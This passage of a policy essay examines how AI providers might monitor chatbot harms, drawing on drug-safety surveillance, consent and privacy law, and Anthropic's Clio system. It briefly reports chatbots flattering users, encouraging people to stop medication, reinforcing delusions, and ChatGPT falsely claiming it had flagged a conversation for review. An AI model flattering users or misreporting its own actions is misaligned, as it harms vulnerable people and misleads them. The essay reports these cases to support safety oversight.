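where p is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the share of those that the software finds, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Perfect recall makes r equal to 1, so in this example the only way to improve the result is to reduce f. For half the flags to be true, the software could wrongly flag only about 5 harmless conversations in 100,000.

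A provider that reported all its flags as cases would overstate this harm 21 times. It can correct the total if people check a random sample of conversations to find out how often the software is wrong:

estimated share of harmful conversations = (q − f) / (r − f)

where q is the share of conversations that the software flagged. But the correction is fragile. If the checkers put the number of false flags at 90 per 100,000 when it is really 100, they will estimate 15 harmful conversations per 100,000 instead of 5. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, that small differences in measurement can have a large effect. It explains that it has to accept some false flags in order to find enough true cases, but it doesn't publish the rate of either false flags or missed cases.

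False flags also use up reviewers' time. At a million conversations a day, the software in this example would raise 1,050 flags. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need 11 people working eight-hour days. They would read 1,000 harmless conversations, many probably about painful subjects, to find 50 harmful ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

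A second, more careful check can remove most of the false flags. If it removed 95 of the 100 false flags and lost one of the 5 true ones, 4 of the remaining 9 flags would be true. A provider that only wants to know whether a new version is worse may not need to check every flag, as long as the number of false flags stays steady. But if the harm doubled, the total number of unchecked flags would rise only from 105 to 110, so the change would be slow to detect.

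Software that raises fewer false flags usually misses more real cases, and outsiders rarely know how many. ChatGPT can notify parents when a teenager's conversations suggest self-harm. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, listed how often the system misses an alert it should send among the unknowns. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that some of these alerts did fail.

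### Asking the people affected

A monitoring scheme can ask people to report harm instead of searching everyone's conversations. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), a proposal first posted in 2025, describes how this might work. People report particular experiences with one named AI system. An administrator combines the reports over time, and a pattern in them, such as an unusual number about the same problem, leads to action. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they provide little information about how any one system behaves.

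One model for the proposal is VAERS, the American system that collects reports of suspected harms after vaccination. Staff compare the number of reports of a condition with the number they would normally expect. Early in the Covid vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

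ChatGPT users have already shown that reports can work. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people and agree with them, sometimes dangerously. Users posted examples on Twitter, including some in which ChatGPT had encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was unusually easy to notice and to joke about. Reddit posts from around the same time described severe delusions after long use of ChatGPT but led to no comparable response. OpenAI's executives had been receiving emails about strange conversations since March, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, but a handful of emails can't show how common a problem is.

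Reporting has a privacy advantage because people choose what to send. People who don't appear in the provider's log can also report harm. For example, a wife can report what happened to her husband, and a patient can report a mistake in a letter that a doctor wrote with AI. OpenAI already accepts reports about ChatGPT conversations that people have shared, but at the time of writing, Dai and colleagues knew of no widely used public scheme that combined reports about an AI system in the way they propose.

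Many people never report harm, and those with delusions may be especially unlikely to. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's study, approval rates were below average for conversations in which the chatbot had apparently distorted users' value judgements or actions, but users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them kept rating their conversations favourably. A chatbot can also mislead someone who does try to report harm. Futurism describes a case in which ChatGPT told a user with delusions that it had flagged the conversation for review, which it could not do.

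Like the reports the FDA receives about drugs, these reports don't show how often the product was used. If people send 300 reports about one model version and 100 about another, the first looks worse. But if they used the first 10 million times and the second a million times, the second drew more than three times as many reports per use. A provider that hosts its own model can count the uses exactly, which is an advantage over medicine. Even so, the second version's users may be more likely to report if newspapers have just written about it. Dai and colleagues suggest setting limits on how much reporting rates could plausibly differ between groups, or checking some reports against other evidence.

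It also matters who collects the reports. An AI provider can compare them with its logs and change the model, but it can also ignore them or keep the findings to itself. A charity or government agency is more independent, but it knows little beyond what people send in, and charities often run out of money. A hospital is better placed to collect reports about the tools its own staff use. Dai and colleagues describe a project in which clinicians report mistakes by software that writes appointment notes, and the hospital can pass their comments to the supplier or change its own guidance.

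### Linking logs to outcomes

Flags and reports cannot show how much more often a chatbot's users become ill than other people. Researchers could find out by matching chatbot accounts with health records to see who was later admitted to a psychiatric hospital, but the matched file would be extremely sensitive.

The file would have to include people who did not become ill. To know whether heavy users have more hospital admissions, researchers also need data on heavy users who stayed well and people who rarely or never used the chatbot. They would therefore have to match the records of millions of mostly healthy people by name, date of birth or email address, and note what each had discussed and whether each had been in hospital. Even without transcripts, the file might show anyone who obtained it that a named person had discussed suicide and been admitted a week later.

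The matching would also contain mistakes, because some people use a chatbot without logging in, share an account or give a false age. If these mistakes put other people's admissions on users' records roughly at random, a real difference between heavy and light users would look smaller.

Court records may contain both a person's conversations with an AI system and what happened to that person. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a court had coordinated several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and it acknowledged that such cases involve private information. But lawsuits cover only people who had a reason and the means to sue, and the two sides dispute the cause. Like the report of the infant with low blood sugar that led the FDA to query Sentinel, a lawsuit can suggest a harm to look for but can't show how often it occurs.

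Some outcomes become known because they make the news. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed a user's descriptions of gun violence in June 2025, and that management decided not to contact the police. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Most outcomes, such as a broken marriage or a return to hospital, never reach the news.

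Stein and colleagues suggest less intrusive sources, including conversations that people choose to donate and regional totals of AI use. Donors could also agree to share health information, though people experiencing a delusion may not volunteer. Regional totals need no personal data, but places with more chatbot use also differ from others in age, income and access to psychiatrists. I expect researchers will get new questions from these comparisons more often than answers.

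In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) accept that consumer chatbots may need lighter monitoring than AI in industry, and warn that government scanning of people's conversations would limit political freedom. The fracture tool and the chatbot support that distinction, because a hospital can connect a missed fracture to its outcome in its own records, whereas connecting a chatbot user's delusion to its outcome means combining records that have always been separate.

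### A minimal shared table

Companies could still share a good deal without sharing conversations. A very small common data model for AI, serving the same purpose as Sentinel's, might need only six columns. The numbers here are invented:

| Week starting | Model version | Type of use | Flag category | Severity | Count of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov 2026 | A | Emotional support | None | – | 1,998,300 |
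| 2 Nov 2026 | A | Emotional support | Possible delusion | Moderate | 1,400 |
| 2 Nov 2026 | A | Emotional support | Possible delusion | Severe | 300 |
| 2 Nov 2026 | B | Emotional support | None | – | 499,200 |
| 2 Nov 2026 | B | Emotional support | Possible delusion | Moderate | 600 |
| 2 Nov 2026 | B | Emotional support | Possible delusion | Severe | 200 |

The rows marked "None" matter most, because they supply the denominator. Version A has a larger number of severe flags than version B, but it was used 2 million times and B 500,000 times, so the rates are 15 per 100,000 uses for A and 40 for B. If one conversation could have two flags, the companies would need a rule, such as counting only the more serious one, or the total would be too high.

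Each column needs a precise definition. OpenAI's explanation in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* shows that the flattering update of April 2025 was still called GPT-4o, so "model version" has to identify the exact update, not just the product. "Count of uses" needs to specify which customers it covers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), for example, counts messages on consumer plans and leaves out business and education customers. A seventh column should probably give the version of the flagging software, because OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. When a company changes its definitions, it could apply both the old and new ones to the same week's conversations to see how much of any rise comes from the change.

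The table doesn't record what happened to users. It also can't show whether 300 severe flags came from 300 people or from 30 people with ten each. If version B attracted more people who were already ill, the table wouldn't show that either. To adjust for this, as Bradley's team did with kidney failure, an analyst would need user information that the table was designed to omit.

Software that judges each conversation separately misses some risks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside an earlier conversation. OpenAI therefore has a model write short, temporary notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use later. In tests, these notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A provider could use similar notes to count people instead of conversations,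 but it would have to keep a record of each person's warning signs.

The fixed list of categories is also a limitation, because software can count only harms that somebody has already defined. If companies had been sharing a table like this in April 2025, with columns for delusions and self-harm but no category for flattery, much of what users complained about would have gone into the rows marked "None".

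## Getting the right to use the data: consent and data-sharing law

The finished table would name nobody, but to fill it in, software would have to examine every conversation and judge whether the user might be deluded. Sentinel's insurers likewise run the FDA's programs over millions of people's records without asking them first. There is an ethical argument for doing this in medicine, and a provision of American law permits it, but both depend on facts about healthcare that may not be true of chatbots.

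### The ethical case for not asking every time

Since the 1970s, American rules have separated medical research from ordinary practice. A researcher who wants to compare two treatments needs approval from an ethics committee and usually each patient's consent. A hospital that switches from one treatment to the other doesn't need the committee's approval, even if nobody checks whether the switch helped.

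Faden, Kass, Goodman and colleagues argued in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013) that this separation serves patients badly. Their example is a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein. The programme had saved thousands of lives in intensive care, but worries about research oversight almost stopped its expansion. Few people expressed similar worry about the roughly 30,000 Americans who died of such infections each year. The rules also gave hospitals a reason to redesign worthwhile projects so that they would not count as research, even if this made the results less useful.

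Their framework drops the distinction and uses seven obligations to judge every learning activity. None automatically outranks another. Six fall on clinicians, hospitals, insurers and researchers, though not all six apply to every group. They should respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgement, give each patient the best care they can, avoid imposing non-clinical risks such as a loss of privacy, reduce unjust inequalities, and keep learning from the care they provide. The seventh falls on patients, who should contribute to that learning.

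Placing a duty on patients departed from earlier research ethics, and Faden and colleagues give two reasons for it. The first is that everyone has an interest in good, affordable care, and the knowledge this requires can come only from very large numbers of patients. The second is that each patient benefits from what doctors learned from earlier patients, and so owes something comparable in return. Paying a bill or a tax does not meet this obligation, because money can't replace the information.

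The duty would usually cover reviews of de-identified records, provided the work is likely to improve care and the data are secure. It would not cover a trial of an experimental device, which still needs each patient's consent. Hospitals must also tell patients what learning is going on, even when it doesn't require their permission. According to the framework, these conditions were probably met in health systems that had secure electronic records and could change their own care in response to the results. On this view, an organisation has a much weaker claim to people's records if it doesn't change anything in response to what it learns from them.

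The Incidental Economist's *The learning health care system*, a blog post, objects that Faden's group set out a moral framework without justifying it. That is a little harsh, since the group does argue from common purpose and reciprocity, but those arguments don't fully support the framework. A patient's duty to contribute doesn't obviously entitle a hospital to take the contribution without asking. Reciprocity also has little force for people who received poor care or couldn't afford any.

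Robert Steel has argued against limiting compulsory research to minimal risk, and Faden and Kass (2022) replied in *Learning Health Care and the Obligation to Participate in Research*. Drug-safety monitoring doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. It uses existing records and doesn't change patients' treatment, so its main risk is to privacy.

### Research, operations and public health in American law

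American law kept the distinction that the framework would abolish. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. HIPAA, the health privacy law of 1996, has its own rules about when a hospital or insurer may use a patient's records. Under the two together, the purpose of a study can matter more than what it does to the data:

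| Who counts the bleeds, and why | How the law classifies it | Does each patient have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| A university wants to publish a comparison of two blood thinners | Research | Usually, unless a review board waives the requirement or the data are sufficiently de-identified |
| A hospital wants to reduce bleeding on its own wards | Healthcare operations | No |
| The FDA wants to know whether a drug's label needs a warning | Public health | No |

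HIPAA lets a hospital or insurer disclose records without the patient's authorisation to a public health authority that the law authorises to collect them for preventing disease or injury, including through surveillance. An agency's contractors count as part of the public health authority, so the Sentinel Operations Center can receive results on the FDA's behalf. In 2010, the federal office that oversees research on human subjects decided that its regulations, known as the Common Rule, did not apply to Sentinel. A later revision of the Rule explicitly excluded public health surveillance.

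Sentinel doesn't need consent because Congress gave a public agency the job of looking for drug harms. Keeping the records with the insurers makes a breach less likely and the arrangement easier to accept, but it doesn't create the legal right to use the data. HIPAA permits these disclosures but doesn't require them, and the insurers take part under contract.

Whether HIPAA applies depends on which organisation holds the information. If a hospital uses a hosted model to draft a discharge letter, the model's provider is normally the hospital's "business associate" and may use the text only as the law and their contract allow. If the patient goes home and pastes the same letter into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't apply to that copy. The chatbot's provider is then bound mainly by consumer-protection law, state privacy laws and its own promises. An American chatbot company may therefore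 have more freedom than a hospital to analyse medical conversations, even without the public purpose that justifies Sentinel.

### England's opt-outs

A programme can have a legal basis and still fail because people don't trust it. In 2013, England's health service planned care.data, which would copy coded information from family doctors' records into a central database and link it to hospital records. In January 2014, the service sent every household a leaflet that didn't mention care.data by name or include an opt-out form, and many people didn't remember receiving it. Newspapers then reported that insurance actuaries had obtained older hospital data. The service paused the programme in February 2014 and closed it in July 2016.

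By then about 1.2 million people, or 2.2% of patients, had told their doctors not to let the central body pass on their identifiable data. For a time, the body failed to apply about 700,000 of these objections. Applying them as written could have stopped people from receiving services they still wanted, such as invitations to cancer screening.

The service tried again in May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It would have started collecting patients' records from family doctors on 1 July, and patients had about six weeks to object. More than a million people opted out in June. By autumn the total had passed 3 million, about one patient in twenty. The government postponed the plan to September, then indefinitely. It promised not to start collecting data until researchers were required to work inside a secure environment and patients who opted out late could have their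 data deleted.

OpenSAFELY was already analysing records from most English family doctors at the time, and it provoked nothing like this reaction. The comparison is imperfect because OpenSAFELY had the Covid emergency in its favour. But it also left the records where they were and published a log of every analysis, whereas the 2021 plan required people to trust a new central copy before they could see how it would be used.

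### The European Health Data Space

The EU has tried to settle these questions in a single law, the European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force on 26 March 2025. Its main rules on secondary use, meaning the use of health data for something other than treating the patient, apply from 26 March 2029, or from 26 March 2031 for some kinds of data, including genetic data.

Hospitals and other data holders will have to make their data available to applicants who obtain a permit from a national health data access body. Permitted purposes include public health surveillance, checking the safety of medicines and devices, research, and the training and testing of AI systems used in healthcare. Applicants may not use the data to set insurance premiums, market products or make decisions that harm the people it describes. They must work in a secure environment and may export only results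 that do not identify anyone.

Patients' data can be used without their consent. The Commission's 2022 proposal gave them no right to refuse, but the final law lets anyone opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their mind later. A country may override the opt-out for certain public bodies if the purpose is important enough, such as monitoring the safety of medicines, and those bodies can't get the data in time by other means.

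An ordinary chatbot log is probably outside this system, because the regulation covers listed kinds of health data, such as medical records, insurance claims and data from wellness apps. But the system could eventually help researchers track outcomes, for example by letting someone studying a diagnostic AI tool request hospital records under a permit. Matching those records to the provider's logs would need a further legal basis.

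### Whether the same reasons apply to AI users

A doctor has professional duties to act in the patient's interest and keep the patient's secrets. A chatbot provider has a contract with its users and may be liable for a defective product, but it has no comparable professional duties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company could have to produce users' most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit (quoted in Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*). He has also called for conversations with AI to have the same protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer (Altman, 2025, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*).

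That proposal would still allow monitoring, because Altman wants exceptions for automated systems that look for serious misuse and for human review of critical risks, such as threats to someone's life. Medical secrecy also has exceptions, such as doctors' duty to report certain infectious diseases. But public authorities set those exceptions, while the ones in OpenAI's proposal would mostly describe what the company already wants to do.

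The argument from reciprocity is also weaker, because much of the gain from studying chatbot conversations goes to a company competing for customers, whereas a healthcare system is meant to care for everybody. Chatbot users still benefit when a provider learns from its mistakes, and a user who gets a safer answer about medication owes something to whoever got the earlier, dangerous one. A provider could strengthen its claim by publishing its findings and giving them to competitors, so that users of every chatbot benefit.

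The provider also has a financial interest in what the monitoring finds. If it finds harm in its own logs, it may face lawsuits and lose sales, whereas an insurer in Sentinel loses nothing if a blood thinner turns out to cause bleeding. Drug companies have the same conflict of interest as AI providers, so the law requires them to pass reports of serious harm to regulators.

AI providers often rely for permission to use data on a sentence in their terms of service, a long document that few users open. This hardly meets the standard set by the framework for learning healthcare, which would accept monitoring without consent in some cases but requires institutions to tell people plainly what they are doing.

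### Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Project Lily is the company's internal name for the work. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably did not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

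Removing a name from a conversation doesn't remove everything that identifies its author. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses and roughly where the person lives. On its page about its filtering model, OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there isn't much context.

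Project Lily is closer to what a hospital would call operations than to public health. Reviewers check whether ChatGPT answers the question and avoids flattery, condescension and emojis. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), this work is separate from that of the teams who look for threats of harm or self-harm. But product work and safety work overlap. Reducing flattery improves the product, and after the April 2025 update it is plainly a safety measure too. A company allowed to use any conversation for "safety" could probably describe most product testing as safety work.

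OpenAI may use consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out. Constantin reports that Anthropic also has people review chats from users who switch a setting on, and that Google's Gemini displays a line saying that people review some saved chats. OpenAI did not answer when the reporter asked where it told users about human review, but pointed to a help page after the story came out. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects to personalise its AI could see certain personal information.

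Project Lily weakens one argument against safety monitoring, because a company that lets contractors read conversations to improve its chatbot's tone can't easily claim that privacy forbids it from counting possible delusions. The project also makes public consent harder to win, because people who discover that strangers were reading their conversations may not distinguish between safety monitoring and product work.

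### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court order can force a provider to break its promises to users. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and wanted evidence of ChatGPT's responses to users. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Mink (2025) notes in *OpenAI's big privacy problem* that the order covered conversations users had deleted. The order excluded some business customers' data, including data under zero-retention agreements.

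OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025. The Times then sought a sample of 20 million stored conversations. OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), but the court ordered the company to hand over a de-identified sample of that size, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users had no part in the copyright dispute, and most of their conversations probably had nothing to do with newspapers.

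A monitoring scheme that keeps every transcript for years would create more material for such orders. If the provider produces its weekly counts and then deletes the transcripts on schedule, a later court can obtain little more than the counts. But then nobody can search the old transcripts for a harm that was missing from the original list, as flattery would have been in early 2025. As a compromise, the provider could keep a small random sample for longer under stricter controls.

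In the United States, federally funded health researchers who collect sensitive, identifiable information get a certificate of confidentiality, which generally prevents courts from forcing them to identify participants. AI monitoring has no such protection, but a law could give it to records kept only for monitoring. The protection should not cover the provider's ordinary business records, because a company could then hide evidence of harm by calling it safety data.

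### What European privacy law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to consumer chatbots as well as hospitals. A company needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is one, but it must be specific, informed and freely given, so accepting general terms of service is not normally enough. The most likely ground for safety monitoring is "legitimate interests", which requires the company to show that users' rights do not outweigh its need for the data. Users can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

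Health data need a further justification. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules apply if even one item is sensitive. Many chatbot conversations mention an illness, a medicine or a low mood. Flagging a conversation as "possible delusion" probably creates new health data even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis.

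A company can satisfy the stricter rules with each user's explicit consent. The other plausible routes, which cover public health, substantial public interest, and research or statistics, require a basis in EU or national law. Without such a law, a company cannot be sure it may legally count signs of psychosis among all its European users, however carefully it protects the results.

The GDPR also limits the reuse of data for new purposes. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has supplied the information to get an answer. The regulation treats later statistical use as compatible with that purpose if there are safeguards, but the statistics can't be used to support decisions about a particular person. A provider could therefore count conversations about suicide under the statistical rules, but would need a different justification to contact a user's parents or the police, even if the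 same flag were used for both.

### When data stop being personal

Properly anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR, although the work of producing them does not. Very small counts may not qualify as anonymous.

Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name and somebody keeps the key, are harder to classify. The leading case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some comments to the consultants Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without telling the writers beforehand.

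*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, reports a ruling that coded data aren't always personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments the Board sent to Deloitte might not be personal data for Deloitte if it really couldn't identify the writers. But the Board could identify them, so it had to tell them about the transfer in advance. The Court also held that a person's opinions are necessarily linked to that person. It decided the case under the privacy regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

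An AI provider could therefore sometimes send coded records to an outside safety institute that would not have to treat them as personal data. Full conversations would rarely qualify, because people mention their jobs, relatives and home towns. The provider would still have to tell users about the sharing when it collected their data. Constantin applies the same reasoning to Project Lily, arguing that OpenAI has this duty whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt.

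### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of its GDPR changes had become law by late October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October and that talks can start once the European Parliament has its own. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in Parliament's largest group had paused its work. Parliament approved a simplification of the AI Act, a separate law, in June 2026.

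The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states' text keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states also support an exception, with safeguards, for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. This exception could matter more for monitoring. If "operation" includes checking a model for harm, it might remove much of the present uncertainty about flags that reveal illness.

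The other is a general rule on AI and legitimate interests. The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the draft would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", and that the added safeguards only repeat existing duties. noyb opposes the draft, and courts might read it more narrowly. If noyb is right, the rule would allow safety monitoring only as a side effect of allowing nearly everything else, and a provider could search conversations for harm without having to report what it found.

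The package would also define "scientific research" in the GDPR for the first time. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law currently defines the term in its operative provisions, so other laws may borrow the new definition. A broad definition could let providers claim research exemptions for internal product studies. Europe would then have a version of the problem Faden's group described in America, where organisations choose how to label their work based on the rules attached to each label.

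### How opt-outs distort the results

People who agree to share data may differ from those who don't. The Canadian stroke registry is an extreme example. Tu, Willison and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004 that nurses who had to ask each patient for consent enrolled only about half in the registry's second phase. Of the enrolled patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others. A registry limited to consenting patients would have put the death rate at about half its true level, largely because the sickest patients died or left before anyone could ask them. Ontario later allowed the registry to collect data without consent.

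That registry required people to opt in. An opt-out usually loses far fewer people, so the error is smaller:

true rate − measured rate = o × (h − m)

where o is the share of people who opt out, h is the rate of harm among them, and m is the rate among everyone else. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users opt out, as in England, and severe delusions affect 30 in 100,000 of them and 10 in 100,000 of the rest. The true rate is 11, and the provider measures 10. But if it had used an opt-in and only 20% of users had joined, with the same two rates, the true figure would be 26 and the provider would still measure 10.

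A small bias can matter more when the provider compares two versions. If the data included everyone for version A, and the same 5% opted out before version B, the measured rate would fall from 11 to 10 even though the two versions were equally safe. A scandal like Project Lily could cause that kind of change. People who fear surveillance might be the first to opt out, and some of them will have the delusions that the monitoring is meant to find.

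This is the best reason to allow no opt-out from safety monitoring. Nobody can withdraw from Sentinel individually, and everyone who takes medicines benefits from it. The case is stronger for deliberate misuse, because people planning crimes would be especially likely to opt out.

But compulsory monitoring may drive people away. A user who can't opt out can switch to another provider or run an open-weight model at home, and then nobody can count the harm. Patients have fewer alternatives to a hospital. Users who stay may also stop mentioning the things that matter, which would bias the data without a record of who had held back.

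It seems best to set different consent rules for different uses. If software only counts a conversation toward a total and the provider soon deletes the individual result, the intrusion is small and an opt-out would do more harm than good. Users should be able to refuse to let a person read their conversations for general safety research. Linking a conversation to a hospital record should require explicit consent unless a public body has a specific legal power to link them. The provider could publish how many people opt out, by country and model version, so that outsiders could estimate the error that opt-outs might cause.

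A voluntary scheme with tight limits has some precedent. When Apple tested whether adding an identity card to its phone app worked equally well for different groups, it asked users to opt in, told them what they would share, and kept the data for 90 days. *Eyes Off My Data*, a paper from Partnership on AI, approved of these choices. But the experts Partnership on AI consulted concluded that privacy-preserving methods of analysis were not enough on their own to address the risks of collecting sensitive information. Even if encryption hides people's answers from the analyst, the analyst still needs the right to ask for them.

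### What a public-health mandate for AI would need

A mandate like Sentinel's would start with a law making a public body responsible for finding harms from AI. The FDA's powers cover AI products that count as medical devices, but not everything people ask a general chatbot. The body would need power to require answers from providers, since HIPAA-style permission to share data would let a company with bad results decline to take part. The body would also need some independence from the police and ministers, or users would have good reason to see it as a way for governments to read their conversations.

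The law would have to list the kinds of harm the body may look for, with a public procedure for adding new ones. Otherwise the body could start treating unpopular political opinions as a safety problem. Providers would normally run the body's checks on their own systems and return counts. A request for individual conversations would need a stated reason, approval from somebody outside the investigation and a deadline for deletion. The law should forbid anyone who receives the data from using it for advertising, training commercial models, setting insurance premiums or investigating users for unrelated offences.

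In Europe, the same law could supply the legal basis that the GDPR requires for processing health data. In the United States, it would have to specify how its powers fit with HIPAA when a hospital is the deployer, and how far courts can demand the monitoring records. In both places, users would need clear notice when they start a conversation, specific enough that a ChatGPT user would have learned about Project Lily from it.

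The public body would also have to publish its results and be able to act on them. By the standard Faden and colleagues set for hospitals, people have a duty to contribute only if their contribution is likely to improve the service. If the body could only store the counts it received, users would have little reason to supply them. Duties to report particular incidents would help, but they wouldn't replace regular counts that include the uses in which nothing went wrong.

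## Summarising conversations inside one company

A provider required to report counts of harm would need a way to summarise millions of conversations in a short table without letting its staff browse them. Since 2024, several providers have used language models for this. The models read individual conversations, and most staff see only what large groups of conversations have in common.

The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) present as a way to study how people use Claude and to notice risks that nobody predicted. Clio reduces the number of people who see what a particular user wrote. Anthropic still keeps the logs on its servers, so Clio doesn't protect them from theft or court orders.

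### How Clio works

Suppose a woman tells Claude which village she lives in, says she has taken an antidepressant for three years, and asks how to stop. Clio first has a small, cheap model answer a set question about the conversation, such as what the user wants. Clio instructs the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so its answer might be "the user asked how to stop taking an antidepressant". Anthropic calls this answer a facet. Clio computes simple facets, such as the number of messages, without a model.

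Another program turns each facet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Each conversation is now a point in space, and a standard method called k-means sorts the points into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The woman's question will probably be in a cluster with other questions about coming off medication.

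Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person might have fifty conversations about the same illness.

For each remaining cluster, a larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description. It compares 50 facets from inside the cluster with 50 from just outside to identify what sets the cluster apart. It too has instructions to leave out private information. A model then scores every description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5. Anthropic accepts a score of 3, which means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes descriptions that could identify a person, a small business or a small village. Staff can browse the rest on a map, or in a tree that runs from broad topics to narrow ones.

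In 2024, running all this on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

### What Clio found in 2024

Anthropic's team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. A second set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, is more relevant to finding harms, and Clio got 84% of it right. The team thinks accuracy was lower partly because its models tended to avoid writing about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

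An automated checker looked for private information in 5,000 real conversations at each stage. It found some in about 10% of the conversations, about 1.5% of the facets and none of the cluster descriptions. The checker was itself a language model, but it had given the right answer on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

Clio also found misuse that nobody could have spotted in a single conversation. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but they all came from an automated spam operation, which Anthropic banned. Clio also found another network that used one elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude.

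Staff also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing harm detectors. They compared a model's rating of how worrying each cluster was with how often the detectors flagged it. The detectors wrongly flagged CVs, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexual material, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Knowing which harmless subjects cause false flags is valuable when most flags for a rare harm are false.

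These successes are weak evidence of what Clio can find with its privacy protections on. For safety work, Anthropic switched off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Designated reviewers then read suspicious conversations. The spam cluster was large and might have passed the usual minimum, but a smaller operation would have been hidden. In effect, Anthropic built two systems from the same software, a research version that protected users by hiding small clusters and a safety version that relied on limiting who could see the results.

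### Opening the tool to outside researchers

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which it was used by a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received descriptions and counts of clusters, but never the conversations. Anthropic could ask for changes to protect privacy, confidential information or accuracy, or to avoid helping people misuse Claude, but it could not block a finding for being embarrassing.

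The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. People most often brought such work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law and money. Surveys might not have revealed this, since earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept consequential tasks for themselves.

As in OpenSAFELY, the researchers practised on other data first, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An OpenSAFELY program counts codes that a doctor entered, but Anthropic Insights relies on a model's interpretation of free text. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, and nobody could check the categories against the conversations. Anthropic withdrew all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording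 had misled the model.

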